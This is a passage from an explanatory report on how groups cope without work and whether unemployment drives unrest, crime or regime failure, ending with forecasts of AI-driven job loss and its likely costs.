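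The Saudi government was firmer in 2020, when it tripled the sales tax and ended this extra payment, and there was no serious unrest. By then it had jailed many critics and was moving citizens, especially women, into private jobs. Women's participation in the labour force had roughly doubled. Unemployment among Saudis fell to about 7% by 2024, which suggests that citizens used to state salaries could do other work.

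Other Gulf states met more resistance. Kuwaiti oil workers struck for three days in April 2016 against a new pay scale and cut output by more than half on the first day. After the government raised petrol prices, voters gave opposition candidates about half the seats in parliament. The political scientist Michael Herb argues that Kuwait's parliament has held back the private economy because most voters live on state salaries and gain little from private business. In May 2024, after years of deadlock between parliament and cabinet, Kuwait's emir suspended parliament and parts of the constitution for up to four years.

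In Oman, protests over jobs in 2011 led the sultan to promise 50,000 posts, and further protests in 2021 led to a promise of up to 32,000 more. Bahrain had the worst violence. Its Sunni rulers largely kept the Shia majority out of the army and police, which were important sources of state jobs. Mass protests in 2011, mostly by Shia, demanded political rights as well as fair treatment. The government crushed them with the help of Saudi and Emirati forces, and dozens of people died. Oil money did not prevent unrest among citizens who thought the state had denied them their share.

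### The casino dividend

In 1996 the Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians began paying its members part of its casino's profits. Every adult member received the same amount, whatever they earned and whether or not they worked. The payments came twice a year and averaged roughly $4,000 to $6,000 a year. The tribe kept children's shares in a trust fund.

Researchers at Duke University had already been studying children in that part of North Carolina since 1993, when they recruited 1,420 children aged 9, 11 and 13, about a quarter of them American Indian. They interviewed the children every year. It is usually hard to tell whether money helps children, because richer parents differ from poorer ones in many ways. Here, every Cherokee family began receiving money at the same time, for reasons unrelated to how the parents behaved, while their non-Indian neighbours received nothing.

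Costello, Compton and colleagues (2003), in *Relationships between poverty and psychopathology*, compared children's psychiatric symptoms in the four years before and the four years after the casino opened. The payments lifted 14% of the families out of poverty. Beforehand, the children in these families averaged 4.28 symptoms, compared with 2.75 among children who had never been poor. Afterwards, the two groups had about the same number. Children whose families stayed poor did not improve. Aggression and defiance fell, while anxiety and depression did not change. The families who escaped poverty may have differed from those who did not, for example in how much they earned, but the results were similar among non-Indian children whose families left poverty in the same years.

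Akee, Copeland and colleagues (2008), in *Parents' Incomes and Children's Outcomes*, compared children of different ages, because the younger ones spent more of their childhood with the payments. A child who was 9 in 1993 lived with them for six years before turning 18, and one who was 13 for only two. The researchers allowed for how many Cherokee parents each child had and used non-Indian children to account for other changes over time. Four more years of payments raised the chance of finishing high school by 19 by about 15 percentage points. Children from families that had been poor completed almost an extra year of schooling by 21, while other children had no measurable gain. In the published version, an extra $4,000 a year for the poorest households cut the chance of committing a minor crime at 16 or 17 by 22%. The working paper found no fall in violent crime, and no effect on arrests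 between 18 and 21.

Eastern Cherokee parents had better relationships with their children, used drugs less and were arrested less often. They did not work less, however, so their case is evidence about a secure unearned income rather than life without jobs.

Part of the effect on schooling may come from the trust fund. According to the Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians' *EBCI Minors Trust Fund GenWell Program Summary* (2026), young people still need a school-leaving certificate, or something similar, to be paid at 18 or 19. The youngest children in the study stood to receive the most money, so they had the strongest financial reason to finish school.

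The benefits seem to have lasted into adulthood. Copeland, Tong and colleagues (2022), in *Long-term Outcomes of Childhood Family Income Supplements on Adult Functioning*, interviewed 1,266 of the same people at 25 or 30. Those who had grown up with the payments reported 0.58 symptoms of anxiety on average, compared with 1.94 among the others, and about half as many symptoms of depression. They also had better physical health and finances, and the gains were larger for those whose families had received more. But the tribe spent the other half of the casino money on services such as health care, education and housing, which may explain some of these gains.

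Bruckner, Bustos and colleagues (2024), in *Intergenerational effects of a casino-funded family transfer program on educational outcomes*, found that children whose mothers had lived with the payments for ten more years of childhood scored 0.25 standard deviations higher in maths and 0.28 higher in reading than the comparison predicted. The difference arose because these children's scores held steady while their non-Indian neighbours' scores fell.

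However, Tim Bruckner and other researchers found in 2011 that accidental deaths among the Cherokee rose in months with large payments. *Effects of unconditional cash transfers on family processes and wellbeing* describes a randomised trial elsewhere in the United States that gave 1,000 poor mothers of newborns either $333 or $20 a month. After three years, the larger payment had not significantly reduced the hardship mothers reported, and those who received it were, if anything, slightly more distressed. It came to about $4,000 a year, close to one Cherokee adult's share. But many Cherokee children had two parents receiving payments, the dollars were worth more in the 1990s, and the payments had no end date.

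### What the groups that cope have in common

Members of all four groups can usually count on next year's income. Relief in Marienthal, wages in 1990s Russia and South Africa's relief grant were far less dependable. The casino studies suggest that dependable money is beneficial in itself, especially for families that had been poor. The Gulf protests suggest that people will defend such an income when they think they may lose it.

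Pensioners, Haredi scholars and Gulf citizens also have a socially accepted reason for not doing ordinary work, namely age, study or a government post. The German retirement study is the best evidence that having such a reason matters separately from money. Disability benefits may have given former miners in Britain one too, though only by classing them as ill. A jobless 40-year-old who receives the same amount but must look for work that does not exist has no such reason.

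The effect of having a say in politics is harder to judge. Pensioners vote in large numbers, the Haredim have their own parties, and the Cherokee elect the council that controls their payments. *Growing and growing* (McKie, 2026) reports that in March the council approved another annual payment to all members, from its cannabis business. When Russia replaced pensioners' free transport and other benefits with cash in January 2005, pensioners blocked roads in several cities, and the government brought forward a rise in pensions. But citizens of Qatar and the United Arab Emirates are well provided for despite having very limited voting rights. Political influence probably does more to protect an income than to make people content with it. The Cherokee payments may also have strengthened that influence, since children from the poorest households became more likely to vote as adults.

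These groups are useful examples partly because they cope, which also makes them a biased sample. Most of them have all three advantages, so we cannot tell from these four groups whether two would be enough.

### Living on other people's work

A whole country could not live like this on its own labour, because each of these groups depends on other people's work. Workers pay for pensions, Haredi scholars live on their wives' wages and public money, foreigners keep the Gulf economies running, and casino gamblers fund the Cherokee payments. When the casino lost business, one half-yearly payment fell from $4,473 to $3,892.

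The objection is sound as a point about cost, but it does not weaken the evidence about what joblessness does to people. German pensioners became more satisfied because of how they lived, and their satisfaction would presumably have risen just as much if a mine or a machine had funded their pensions. The groups also depend on labour to different degrees. Saudi Aramco, the state oil company, has about 75,000 employees and supplies more than half the revenue of a state with about 35 million residents. Most of that money comes from the value of the oil rather than the work of pumping it. Whether machines could replace the workers who pay for everyone else is a separate question.

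Dependence creates a political problem because the people who pay have to accept the arrangement. Workers mostly accept pensions because they expect to draw one themselves. Israelis who serve in the army do not expect to spend their thirties studying in a kollel, and many reject full-time religious study as a reason for not working, though Haredim consider it the best reason there is. People displaced by machines would also need others to accept their reason for not working, and the machines' owners might never expect to be in the same position.

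Retirement and the Eastern Cherokee's casino payments caused no breakdown of any grade. The Haredim showed no general withdrawal, though their protests against the draft sometimes led to clashes with police. In the Gulf, Bahrain and Oman saw serious disorder in 2011, and Kuwait's constitutional order partly failed in 2024, in a struggle between the emir and parliament rather than a revolt of idle citizens. About 27 million older Japanese had no job in 2025, and about 169,000 Haredi men studied full time in 2023. Most Gulf citizens who wanted work had jobs, as did most Cherokee parents. Pensioners lived on contributions, taxes and savings; Haredi scholars on their wives' wages, state support and charity; Gulf citizens on state salaries; and the Cherokee on wages and the casino dividend.

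## Is there a threshold? Statistics on unemployment, unrest and crime

Germany's regime failed when about one worker in five was unemployed, while South Africa's has survived with one in three. A handful of countries is too few to show whether there is a general threshold, but social scientists have also compared unrest and crime across many countries, districts and years. If institutions tend to fail once unemployment passes some level, such as 30%, these comparisons should show a sudden jump in unrest or crime at that level.

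### How one person can decide whether a crowd riots

*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), by the sociologist Mark Granovetter, gives a reason to doubt that unrest begins at any particular level of unemployment. In its model, each person has a threshold, the share of a crowd that must already be rioting before that person will join in. People with little to lose from an arrest have lower thresholds than respectable citizens.

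Suppose 100 people are standing in a square, and each has a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins in. One has a threshold of 0, one a threshold of 1, one a threshold of 2, and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, the person with threshold 1 joins, then the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 riot. If someone with a threshold of 2 takes the place of the person with threshold 1, the first person still breaks a window, but nobody will join a single rioter, so the riot ends there. The average threshold has risen only from 49.50 to 49.51.

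In general, let F(x) be the share of people whose threshold is x or lower. If a share r of the crowd is rioting now, a share F(r) will be rioting a moment later. The riot stops growing when F(r) = r. In the second crowd, one person in 100 is rioting and only one in 100 has a threshold of 1% or lower, so the riot has already stopped growing.

The same thing happens with more realistic crowds. Granovetter modelled 100 people whose thresholds followed a bell curve with an average of 25. When the standard deviation was below about 12.2, no more than about six people rioted. Just above 12.2, nearly all did, because the wider spread gave a few more people low thresholds, and those people riot first.

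The number of aggrieved people does not determine how many will riot, because it also matters how many others each person must see rioting before joining in, which is that person's threshold. Imagine a town where job losses have left 90 of every 100 people angry enough to riot, but each has a threshold of at least five. No riot starts, because nobody will go first. In another town only 30 people are angry, but their thresholds run from 0 to 29. The first person riots alone, the second joins the first, and so on until all 30 are rioting. Organisers can provide the first rioters, and police who lose control can lower everyone's threshold, as probably happened in South Africa in July 2021.

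Friendships also affect whether people join a riot. Someone with a threshold of 50% will stay out if 48 of 100 people are rioting. But if 20 of the 100 are friends, 15 of those friends are rioting, and each friend counts double, the person will respond as if 63 of 120 people, or 52.5%, had joined. In Granovetter's simulations, friendships could also stop a riot that would have spread among strangers. The jobless people of Marienthal had left their clubs, so they would have had fewer ties that could either spread a riot or stop one.

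Size still matters in Granovetter's reasoning. Suppose each street incident in a city has a 10% chance of growing into a large riot. A small community with one incident a year has a 10% chance of a riot that year, while a large one with ten incidents has a 65% chance, even if its people are no angrier. The sociologist Seymour Spilerman had found that in American cities between 1961 and 1968, the number of Black residents predicted the number and severity of racial disorders much better than living conditions did. Granovetter offered this effect of size as an explanation. A larger jobless population may likewise have more riots because there are more occasions for one to start, but the risk would rise gradually rather than jump at a particular size.

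The model is very simplified, since it assumes that people know exactly how many others are rioting and never act on impulse. If one bystander in the second crowd had joined in on a whim, there would have been two rioters and everyone else would have followed. Nobody can measure thresholds before a riot, so the model also cannot predict one. Macy and Evtushenko write in *Threshold Models Revised* that the model shifted attention from a group's average interest in acting to how that interest is distributed.

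### Budget cuts and unrest in Europe

*Austerity and anarchy*, by Ponticelli and Voth, measures unrest in 24 European countries from 1919 to 2008, using a database compiled from *New York Times* articles. It adds up the general strikes, riots, anti-government demonstrations, political assassinations and attempts to overthrow the government in each country and year. The average was 1.5 incidents per country per year, and the highest count was 38, in Italy in 1947.

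Unrest was more common when governments cut spending. Countries averaged fewer than 1.4 incidents in years when spending rose as a share of national income, 2.7 in years with cuts of more than 3% of national income, and about four in years with cuts of 5% or more. Tax rises made almost no difference to the level of unrest.

These averages could be misleading, because a slump can cause both cuts and unrest. Ponticelli and Voth controlled for economic growth, population, the type of government, the previous year's unrest and lasting differences between countries. With these controls, a cut of 2.5% of national income (one standard deviation) was associated with 0.16 more incidents per 10 million people, about a fifth of the average.

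They also used the fact that governments tend to follow their neighbours' budget decisions. When they counted only the part of each country's cuts that its neighbours' earlier cuts predicted, the effect was ten times as large, at 1.7 incidents. They suggest simple comparisons understate the effect because governments avoid cuts when they fear unrest. That is plausible, but neighbours' cuts predicted a country's own cuts only loosely. Neighbouring countries may also share problems that the calculation did not account for, so the direction of the effect is much more certain than its size.

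Comparable unemployment figures were available only from 1970. In those years, changes in unemployment had no significant effect on unrest, while spending cuts still did. This is weak evidence against a link, because the estimate is so imprecise that a ten-point rise in unemployment could have meant anywhere from 1.5 fewer to 1.5 more incidents per 10 million people. The estimate also covers year-to-year changes in unemployment, so it is of little use for judging countries where the rate stays high for decades.

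Many of the protesters had jobs. In November 1995, French public employees and utility workers began a wave of strikes when the prime minister, Alain Juppé, presented a plan to reduce the deficit. In Italy, protests against pension cuts planned for 1995 peaked in the autumn of 1994, before anyone had lost money. General strikes also depend on people who have jobs, so this measure of unrest probably reflects anger among the employed better than anger among the unemployed.

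The link between budget cuts and unrest held only in full democracies. Ponticelli and Voth offer several possible reasons, including that other regimes repress protests and that newspapers there fail to report them. A lack of reported unrest in a dictatorship with high unemployment is therefore weak evidence that joblessness does no harm.

### The International Labour Organization's unrest index

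The International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work, found a much stronger link with unemployment. It estimated that a one-standard-deviation rise in the unemployment rate increased social unrest by 0.39 standard deviations, about twice the effect of a one-standard-deviation fall in economic growth. Reason's *Pandemic-Related Unemployment and Shutdowns Are a Recipe for Social Unrest*, a March 2020 magazine article, used this figure to warn that the pandemic might bring disorder to the United States.

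The ILO's index combines answers to five questions in the Gallup World Poll, an international opinion survey, and does not count actual riots, strikes or protests. The share of people with no confidence in their national government makes up 35% of the score. Three other shares make up 20% each: people who say their standard of living is getting worse, people dissatisfied with their freedom to choose how they live, and people who say it is a bad time to find a job locally. The last 5% is the share of homes with internet access, which the ILO included because being online helps people organise.

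Unemployment is almost bound to raise an index based partly on a survey question about whether jobs are hard to find. The ILO's estimates imply that a ten-point rise in unemployment adds about 0.09 to the index, which runs from 0 to 1. If that rise led 40 more people in every 100 to say that it was a bad time to find a job, that question alone would add 0.08, so nearly all of the increase could occur without anyone becoming angrier with the government.

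The index also gives odd results for some regions. After allowing for income, growth, unemployment, inflation and debt, the ILO found that the risk of unrest between 2006 and 2012 was higher in rich countries than in the Middle East and North Africa. Yet uprisings brought down the governments of Tunisia, Egypt and Libya during those years.

Even if the index measured unrest well, the ILO's result would not be evidence of a threshold. Its equation assumes that every extra point of unemployment adds the same amount to the index, so it could not have detected a jump. Very few of the 100 countries in the data had unemployment above 25%, the range of most interest here. The ILO has also said that labour market problems are "far from being the only driver of social unrest", as quoted in Public Finance Focus' *ILO warns of widespread social unrest over lack of decent jobs* (2017).

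The United States had serious disorder in 2020, after unemployment jumped to nearly 15%. But the protests began after a police officer in Minneapolis killed George Floyd, and for their first two months most unemployed people were receiving more in benefits than they had earned at work. Joblessness may have given people time to join, but it is hard to attribute the protests to lost income.

### Unemployment and insurgency

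Armies and aid agencies have often paid for jobs in war zones on the theory that a man with a good job has more to lose by joining a rebellion. If so, insurgents should attack more often where unemployment is higher. *Do Working Men Rebel?* (Berman, Callen and colleagues, 2010) tested this prediction in Iraq, Afghanistan and the Philippines. It matched surveys of unemployment with military records of attacks on government and allied forces, including nearly 150,000 incidents in Iraq, and followed the same districts or provinces over time.

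In all three countries, places had fewer attacks when their unemployment was higher. Together, the three results reject the predicted positive link with more than 99.9% confidence. The size of the link is less clear. For Iraq, the paper reports that each extra percentage point of unemployment went with 0.74 fewer attacks per 1,000 people per quarter, which must be a mistake because the average was only 0.26.

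Berman and colleagues do not conclude that joblessness makes people peaceful. Checkpoints and blast walls can stop insurgents but also keep goods and workers from moving, which raises unemployment. Armies also buy information, and poor people may sell it for less. To test these explanations, the researchers looked at how often attacks killed civilians, since insurgents who depend on local people's silence usually try to avoid killing them. In crowded districts, attacks killed civilians more often when unemployment was high, which suggests insurgents there were under more pressure. The researchers could not tell from the data whether checkpoints or informers were responsible.

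Other research fits the original theory better. Berman and colleagues cite a study of rural Colombia in which insurgent violence fell when the prices of farm products rose, and another in which economic shocks led poor Brazilians to invade large estates. Civil wars are also more common in poor countries.

An experiment in Liberia tested the theory on individual men. In *Can Employment Reduce Lawlessness and Rebellion?* (2015), Blattman and Annan evaluated a programme for former fighters and other men affected by the country's civil wars. The study involved 1,123 men in 138 communities, according to *The Impact of Employment on High-Risk Men in Liberia*, a page by the research network J-PAL. The programme offered some of them training in farming, along with tools and start-up supplies.

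Fourteen months after the programme ended, the men who had accepted the offer were farming more, earning more from it and spending fewer hours on illegal work. Between the training and this follow-up, war had broken out in neighbouring Ivory Coast, and recruiters had come looking for mercenaries. An earlier draft by Blattman and Annan reports that men in the programme were 24% less engaged with these recruiters.

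Men who never received their farming supplies but expected a cash payment later instead cut back the most on illegal and mercenary activity. Training without supplies seems to have had little effect. This comparison is less reliable than the main one, because a delivery failure rather than a lottery determined who was left waiting. Still, it suggests that the risk of losing a future payment gives men a strong reason not to go off to fight. A dependable future income might have the same effect on people with no prospect of work.

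The Liberian results can be reconciled with those from Iraq, Afghanistan and the Philippines. A job or an expected payment may keep one man out of a militia, while the number of attacks in a district depends mostly on soldiers, informers and weapons. Insurgent groups are also small, so a country with a million jobless young men has far more potential recruits than a militia needs. Finding work for half of them might not make the militia any smaller.

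### Theft, violence and unemployment

The evidence that unemployment increases crime is stronger for theft than for violence. The economists Steven Raphael and Rudolf Winter-Ebmer compared American states over time and found that property crime rose consistently with unemployment, while the evidence for violent crime was much weaker. They also used changes in unemployment caused by military contracts and oil prices, to make sure that the link was not the result of crime driving away jobs. In a 2004 review of the American research, the economist Steven Levitt estimated that each extra percentage point of unemployment typically raises property crime by about 1% and has no systematic effect on violent crime.

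At that rate, a 20-point rise in unemployment would increase property crime by a little over a fifth. That is a large increase, but it would not return the United States to the levels of the early 1990s, because the property crime rate there fell by about half between 1991 and 2015. The estimate is based on changes in unemployment of a few points, so it may not hold for a rise of 20.

Unemployment can reduce crime as well as increase it. The sociologists David Cantor and Kenneth Land pointed out in 1985 that jobless people have more reason to steal but also spend more time at home, where they deter burglars, and have less worth stealing. This may partly explain why crime kept falling in the United States after 2007 as unemployment doubled from about 5% to 10%. Eric Gould, Bruce Weinberg and David Mustard found that between 1979 and 1997 the falling pay of men without degrees explained more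 of the long-run trend in American crime than unemployment did.

Studies of individuals find larger effects. Diogo Britto, Paolo Pinotti and Breno Sampaio linked the employment and court records of Brazilian workers and found that losing a job in a mass layoff raised the probability of facing criminal charges by about 23%. Young workers accounted for most of the increase, and both violent and property crimes rose. Workers who qualified for unemployment insurance showed no such increase until the payments stopped. Relief in American cities in the 1930s likewise reduced crime only while people received it.

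Unemployment does not explain why some countries are so much more violent than others. In 2013 Spain and South Africa both had unemployment rates of about 25%. South Africa had more than 30 murders per 100,000 people, while Spain had fewer than one.

### Greece and Spain after 2008

Greece and Spain are the best recent test of a threshold among rich democracies. Unemployment in Greece rose from about 8% in 2008 to 27.5% in 2013, and in Spain from about 8% in 2007 to 26.1% in 2013. Youth unemployment exceeded 50% in both countries. Greek output fell by about a quarter, almost as much as American output did after 1929. Both were young democracies, Greece since 1974 and Spain since the late 1970s, and both governments cut spending heavily.

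The worst Greek riots came well before unemployment peaked in 2013. In May 2010, when unemployment was about 12%, three bank employees died in Athens after protesters set fire to their branch during a general strike. In February 2012, when it was about 22%, rioters burned dozens of buildings in the city centre on the night parliament approved further cuts. Large protests had become less frequent by 2013. As in Ponticelli and Voth's data, people seem to have responded to the cuts rather than to the number of unemployed.

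Spain was much calmer. In May 2011 crowds occupied the main square in Madrid and then others across the country, in a movement called the *indignados* (the outraged). Volunteers blocked evictions, as the unemployed councils had done in Chicago in 1931, and in 2015 one of their leaders, Ada Colau, became mayor of Barcelona. *The link between joblessness and social unrest*, a 2011 commentary from the Economic Policy Institute, an American think tank, attributed violent clashes that year in London, New York, Rome and Oakland to austerity and joblessness. Britain, the United States and Italy all had unemployment rates of about 8% or 9% at the time, less than half of Spain's.

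Spain was so peaceful that some economists and business leaders doubted the official rate, then 21%. Reason reports that off-the-books work at one point equalled a quarter of Spain's output. Undeclared work surely helped many families. But the official rate comes from a household survey, so undeclared jobs would inflate it only if people hid them from the interviewers.

Family support was probably more important. In early 2013 Spain had about 1.9 million households, roughly one in nine, in which everyone in the labour force was unemployed. Other households with an unemployed member had at least one person earning a wage. Many families lived partly on grandparents' pensions, and young adults stayed with their parents. In Greece, unemployment benefit was 360 euros a month and lasted at most a year, so the great majority of the 1.3 million unemployed received nothing. In a survey by the country's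 small-business confederation, nearly half of all households said pensions were their main source of income. More than 400,000 Greeks also emigrated.

Anger changed the party systems in Greece and Spain. Greece's main centre-left party, PASOK, fell from 44% of the vote in 2009 to under 5% in January 2015. The left-wing party Syriza rose from under 5% to 36% in the same period and formed a government. It had promised to end austerity, but within months it accepted a new bailout with further cuts. It left office peacefully after losing the 2019 election. In Spain, the left-wing party Podemos, founded in January 2014, won about a fifth of the vote with its allies at the end of 2015.

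The far right gained less. Golden Dawn, a Greek neo-Nazi party, rose from 0.3% of the vote in 2009 to 7% in 2012, about the same as the average fascist vote at its peak in the study of interwar elections in 28 countries. After a party supporter murdered the musician Pavlos Fyssas in 2013, the police arrested the party's leaders, and in 2020 a court convicted them of running a criminal organisation. In Spain no far-right party won seats in the national parliament during the slump. Vox won seats in 2019, after unemployment had fallen to about 14%.

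Yann Algan, Sergei Guriev and colleagues (2017) studied regions across Europe to see whether unemployment itself changed how people voted and whom they trusted. Regions where unemployment rose more after 2008 moved further towards populist and other non-mainstream parties, and people there lost more trust in national and European political institutions. Their trust in one another hardly changed. Regions that had depended on the building boom before 2008 lost more jobs for reasons that had little to do with politics, and the researchers found similar effects when they used only this part of the rise in unemployment. This is stronger evidence than a simple correlation, and it supports the view that unemployment damages confidence in governments without necessarily weakening people's trust in one another.

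Greece had serious disorder and Spain had mass protest with little violence, but neither country's regime came close to failing. At the peak, about 1.3 million Greeks and 6 million Spaniards were unemployed. They lived on relatives' wages and pensions, undeclared work, savings and, especially in Spain, state benefits.

### The highest rates on record

The table shows some of the highest national unemployment rates on record outside wartime. The figures for Germany, Norway and Denmark cover only trade union members or other insured workers, who were more likely than most to lose their jobs. About one in five people in the whole German workforce were unemployed.

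| | Unemployment rate | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Kosovo, 2008 | about 47% | Independence that year, with foreign troops present; heavy emigration |
| Namibia, 2008 | about 38% | Peaceful elections in 2009; later surveys gave lower rates |
| North Macedonia, 2005 | about 37% | Unemployment gradually fell; a crowd stormed parliament in 2017 in a dispute over who would govern |
| South Africa, 2021 | 35.3% | The governing party lost its majority in 2024 and formed a coalition |
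| Bosnia and Herzegovina, 2006 | about 31% | Crowds burned government buildings in several cities in 2014 |
| Greece, 2013 | 27.5% | A left-wing party won power in 2015 and lost it in 2019 |
| Spain, 2013 | 26.1% | New parties entered parliament |
| United States, 1933 | 25.2% | Federal relief, strikes and a change of governing party |
| Argentina, 2002 | about 21% | Recovery under an elected government, after deadly riots in late 2001 |
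| Germany, 1932 (insured workers) | about 44% | Hitler became chancellor in January 1933 |
| Norway, 1933 (insured workers) | about 33% | Labour formed a government in 1935; the fascist party won about 2% of the vote |
| Denmark, 1932 (insured workers) | about 32% | A cross-party deal on relief and farm aid; democracy held |

Germany is the only country in the table whose regime failed soon after unemployment peaked. It also had the highest rate of the three interwar countries measured on the same basis, so these figures alone cannot rule out a threshold between 33% and 44% of insured workers. But regimes have fallen at much lower rates. Unemployment was about 6% in Russia in 1993, and 9% in Egypt and 13% in Tunisia just before their uprisings. In Argentina, the riots of December 2001 killed dozens of people and forced the president to resign when the rate was about 18%, months before it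 peaked. The government had just limited how much people could withdraw from their bank accounts, which hurt many who still had jobs.

Recorded unemployment can be low even where work is scarce. In very poor countries without unemployment benefits, most people cannot afford to search for a job full time, so they sell goods on the street or work on a relative's farm and count as employed. The table therefore mostly contains countries where families or the state could support people while they looked for work.

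Kosovo is the most extreme peacetime case. Only about a quarter of its working-age adults had jobs in 2008, and far fewer women than men were employed. Relatives working in Germany and Switzerland sent home money, foreign governments gave aid, and a NATO-led force helped keep order. Kosovo had deadly ethnic riots in 2004, but the state it declared in 2008 has continued to hold elections and collect taxes. But Kosovo has fewer than two million people, and the support came from economies that still had plenty of work.

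## How displacement by AI would differ from past cases

In Kosovo and most of the other cases, people who still had work supported those who did not, from the same household, another region or another country. If AI took most paid work everywhere, much of that support would disappear. This had not happened by late 2026, so arguments about it rest on forecasts, theory and comparison with the past.

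### The evidence by late 2026

On 13 July 2026 more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, warned in a statement that AI may become radically more powerful within ten years. They said this could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster, bringing risks such as large-scale job loss as well as big gains in living standards. They therefore called on economists, policymakers and technology leaders to start building institutions to steer the transformation (China Daily, *Tech experts, economists warn of rapid AI disruption*, 2026). Within days nearly 2,000 people had signed, according to Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026).

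The main worry in Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) is speed. In it, the economist Anton Korinek says that societies had decades to adapt to steam, electricity and computers, while AI "may give us only a few years". The signatories did not forecast mass unemployment, and many economists do not expect it. In a Wall Street Journal survey from the month before, cited in beSpacific's *We Must Act Now* (2026), eight of 16 leading economists expected AI to cause no net change in the number of jobs, five expected losses and three expected gains.

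American unemployment fell from 4.5% in November 2025 to 4.0% a year later, partly because people left the labour force (Carbonaro, 2026, *What the latest jobs report means for workers in 2027*). In July 2026 Peter McCrory, head of economics at the AI company Anthropic, wrote that he and his colleagues did not see a significant effect of AI on the US labour market. *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports his evidence that unemployment had not risen more among workers whose tasks people often give to Anthropic's model Claude than among other workers, and that Claude did not handle all the tasks of any occupation on the Labor Department's list. McCrory did not expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably within a year. Anthropic sells AI and so has an interest in reassuring people, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has made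 one of the most alarming forecasts.

The evidence on young workers is mixed. In August 2026 the Stanford Digital Economy Lab reported no widespread displacement, but found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity*, a May 2026 essay from Free Systems, cautions that recent graduates' unemployment rate rose above the rate for all workers in late 2018, four years before ChatGPT. Some researchers blame the growing number of graduates, though AI may have made the problem worse. The Stanford result is compatible with McCrory's, because a young person who can't get a programming job and instead works in a bar or returns to university reduces employment in exposed jobs without adding to unemployment.

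### Forecasts of unemployment

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models three possible paths for the United States to 2030, without assigning them probabilities. The table shows its results alongside other forecasts.

| Source | Conditions | Unemployment rate |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei, May 2025 | Within one to five years | 10–20% |
| Economists surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute | Their overall expectation | about 5% |
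| The same economists | Rapid AI progress, 2030 and 2050 | 6% |
| Korinek and colleagues | Modest change, 2030 | 3.9% |
| Korinek and colleagues | Substantial change, 2030 | 4.6% |
| Korinek and colleagues | Extreme change, 2030 | 11.9% |

Amodei said that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office and professional jobs. According to Lichtenberg, Amodei's position has since shifted. In May 2026 he suggested that people whose work was 90% automated would do far more of the remaining 10%. A month later he said that lasting job loss might be "an intrinsic property of the technology".

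Korinek and colleagues calculate the share of tasks AI affects by multiplying the share it can do by how widely firms use it for them. In the extreme scenario, AI can do half of all tasks and firms use it for 60% of those, so it affects 30% of the economy's tasks, or about half of what office and professional workers did in 2025. It more than doubles productivity on these tasks, nearly always replaces workers rather than helping them, and creates no new tasks. Displaced workers take time to find jobs in other occupations. By 2030, office and professional employment has fallen by 21.5%, and 17.9% of these workers are unemployed.

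Even in this scenario, the national unemployment rate is less than half its 1933 level. The unemployment is also not permanent, because displaced workers can become builders and electricians, whose work AI cannot do in the model and whose wages rise by a third relative to an economy without AI. Korinek and colleagues leave out advances in robotics, as well as recessions in which job losses reduce spending and cause more layoffs. Either could make the outcome much worse.

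The same shock could also lower pay. When Korinek and colleagues let office wages fall freely in the extreme scenario, those wages ended 42% lower than they would have been without AI, but national unemployment was only 3.1%. When wages hardly adjusted, unemployment reached 15.2%. A low unemployment rate in 2030 would not prove that AI had left workers unharmed, because some people who could never again earn enough to live on would still be counted as employed.

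The unemployment rate can also understate job loss because it leaves out people who have stopped looking for work. The Forecasting Research Institute asked economists what share of American adults would be working or looking for work in 2050 if AI progressed rapidly, and their forecasts ranged from roughly 45% to 65%. If the share were 45% and 6% of those people were unemployed, only about 42% of adults would have jobs, compared with 59% now, but the unemployment rate would have risen by just two points.

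Forecasts also depend on how capable people think AI will become. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports surveys in which more than half of Anthropic's staff, but only one in twenty American workers, thought AI could handle at least 80% of their current job by 2030. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment. The economists, though, disagreed mainly about what very capable AI would do to the economy, and less about whether it would arrive.

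### Nowhere to move

Earlier machines took over some tasks, and people moved to tasks the machines could not do. Amodei argues that AI is different because it is a "general labor substitute for humans", which could also do the new tasks. He has warned of a lasting underclass of unemployed or very badly paid people. If he is right, a displaced office worker could not leave for a place with jobs, as young people in Raleigh and Leipzig did.

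*AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise* (2026) argues instead that AI is changing the kinds of work people do without causing mass unemployment. It adds that the fear of mass unemployment benefits companies that sell AI and employers who can pay frightened workers less. The small effects in the 2026 figures fit this view, but they would also fit an early stage of the extreme scenario, because the three paths in Korinek and colleagues' model hardly differ before 2028.

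If job losses were national and permanent, they could cause less distress per person or more anger. The British research on social norms found that unemployment hurt people less where it was common. Many jobless Americans in the 1930s blamed themselves, which kept them quiet. A programmer who lost her job along with every other programmer would have less reason for shame, and she could name the companies whose product had replaced her.

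People might also react before the jobs are gone. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), the philosopher Petr Jedlička compares fear of AI to a bank run, in which customers ruin a sound bank because they believe it is about to fail. He uses "social singularity" for a sudden break in social life caused by the expectation of very advanced AI, whether or not such AI arrives. Early reactions have precedents, such as the Italian protests of 1994, which peaked before the planned pension cuts had cost anyone money.

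### What support would cost

If machines do the work, output can rise while employment falls, which gives a government more to redistribute. Suppose a country's 100 adults together produce 100 units, and machines displace 30 of them without reducing output. Paying each displaced person 0.4 units, or 40% of output per adult, would cost the state 12 units, or 12% of output. If output then grew to 125 units and the benefit stayed at 0.4 units, the cost would fall to 9.6% of output.

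In the United States, 40% of output per adult would be roughly $45,000 a year, far more generous than the relief in Marienthal or South Africa's grants. Twelve percent of output is about 70% of what the federal government now collects in taxes, and the payments would come on top of existing pensions and health care. The Netherlands spent 4.2% of national income on disability benefits when its rolls were near their peak, and its politicians considered that a crisis.

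The cost would fall from 12% to 9.6% of output only if the benefit stayed fixed while output grew by a quarter. The benefit would then drop from 40% to 32% of output per adult. The displaced would be no poorer, but they would fall further behind everyone else, and Gurr thought that kind of gap made people angry. If the benefit rose in line with output, the cost would stay at 12%.

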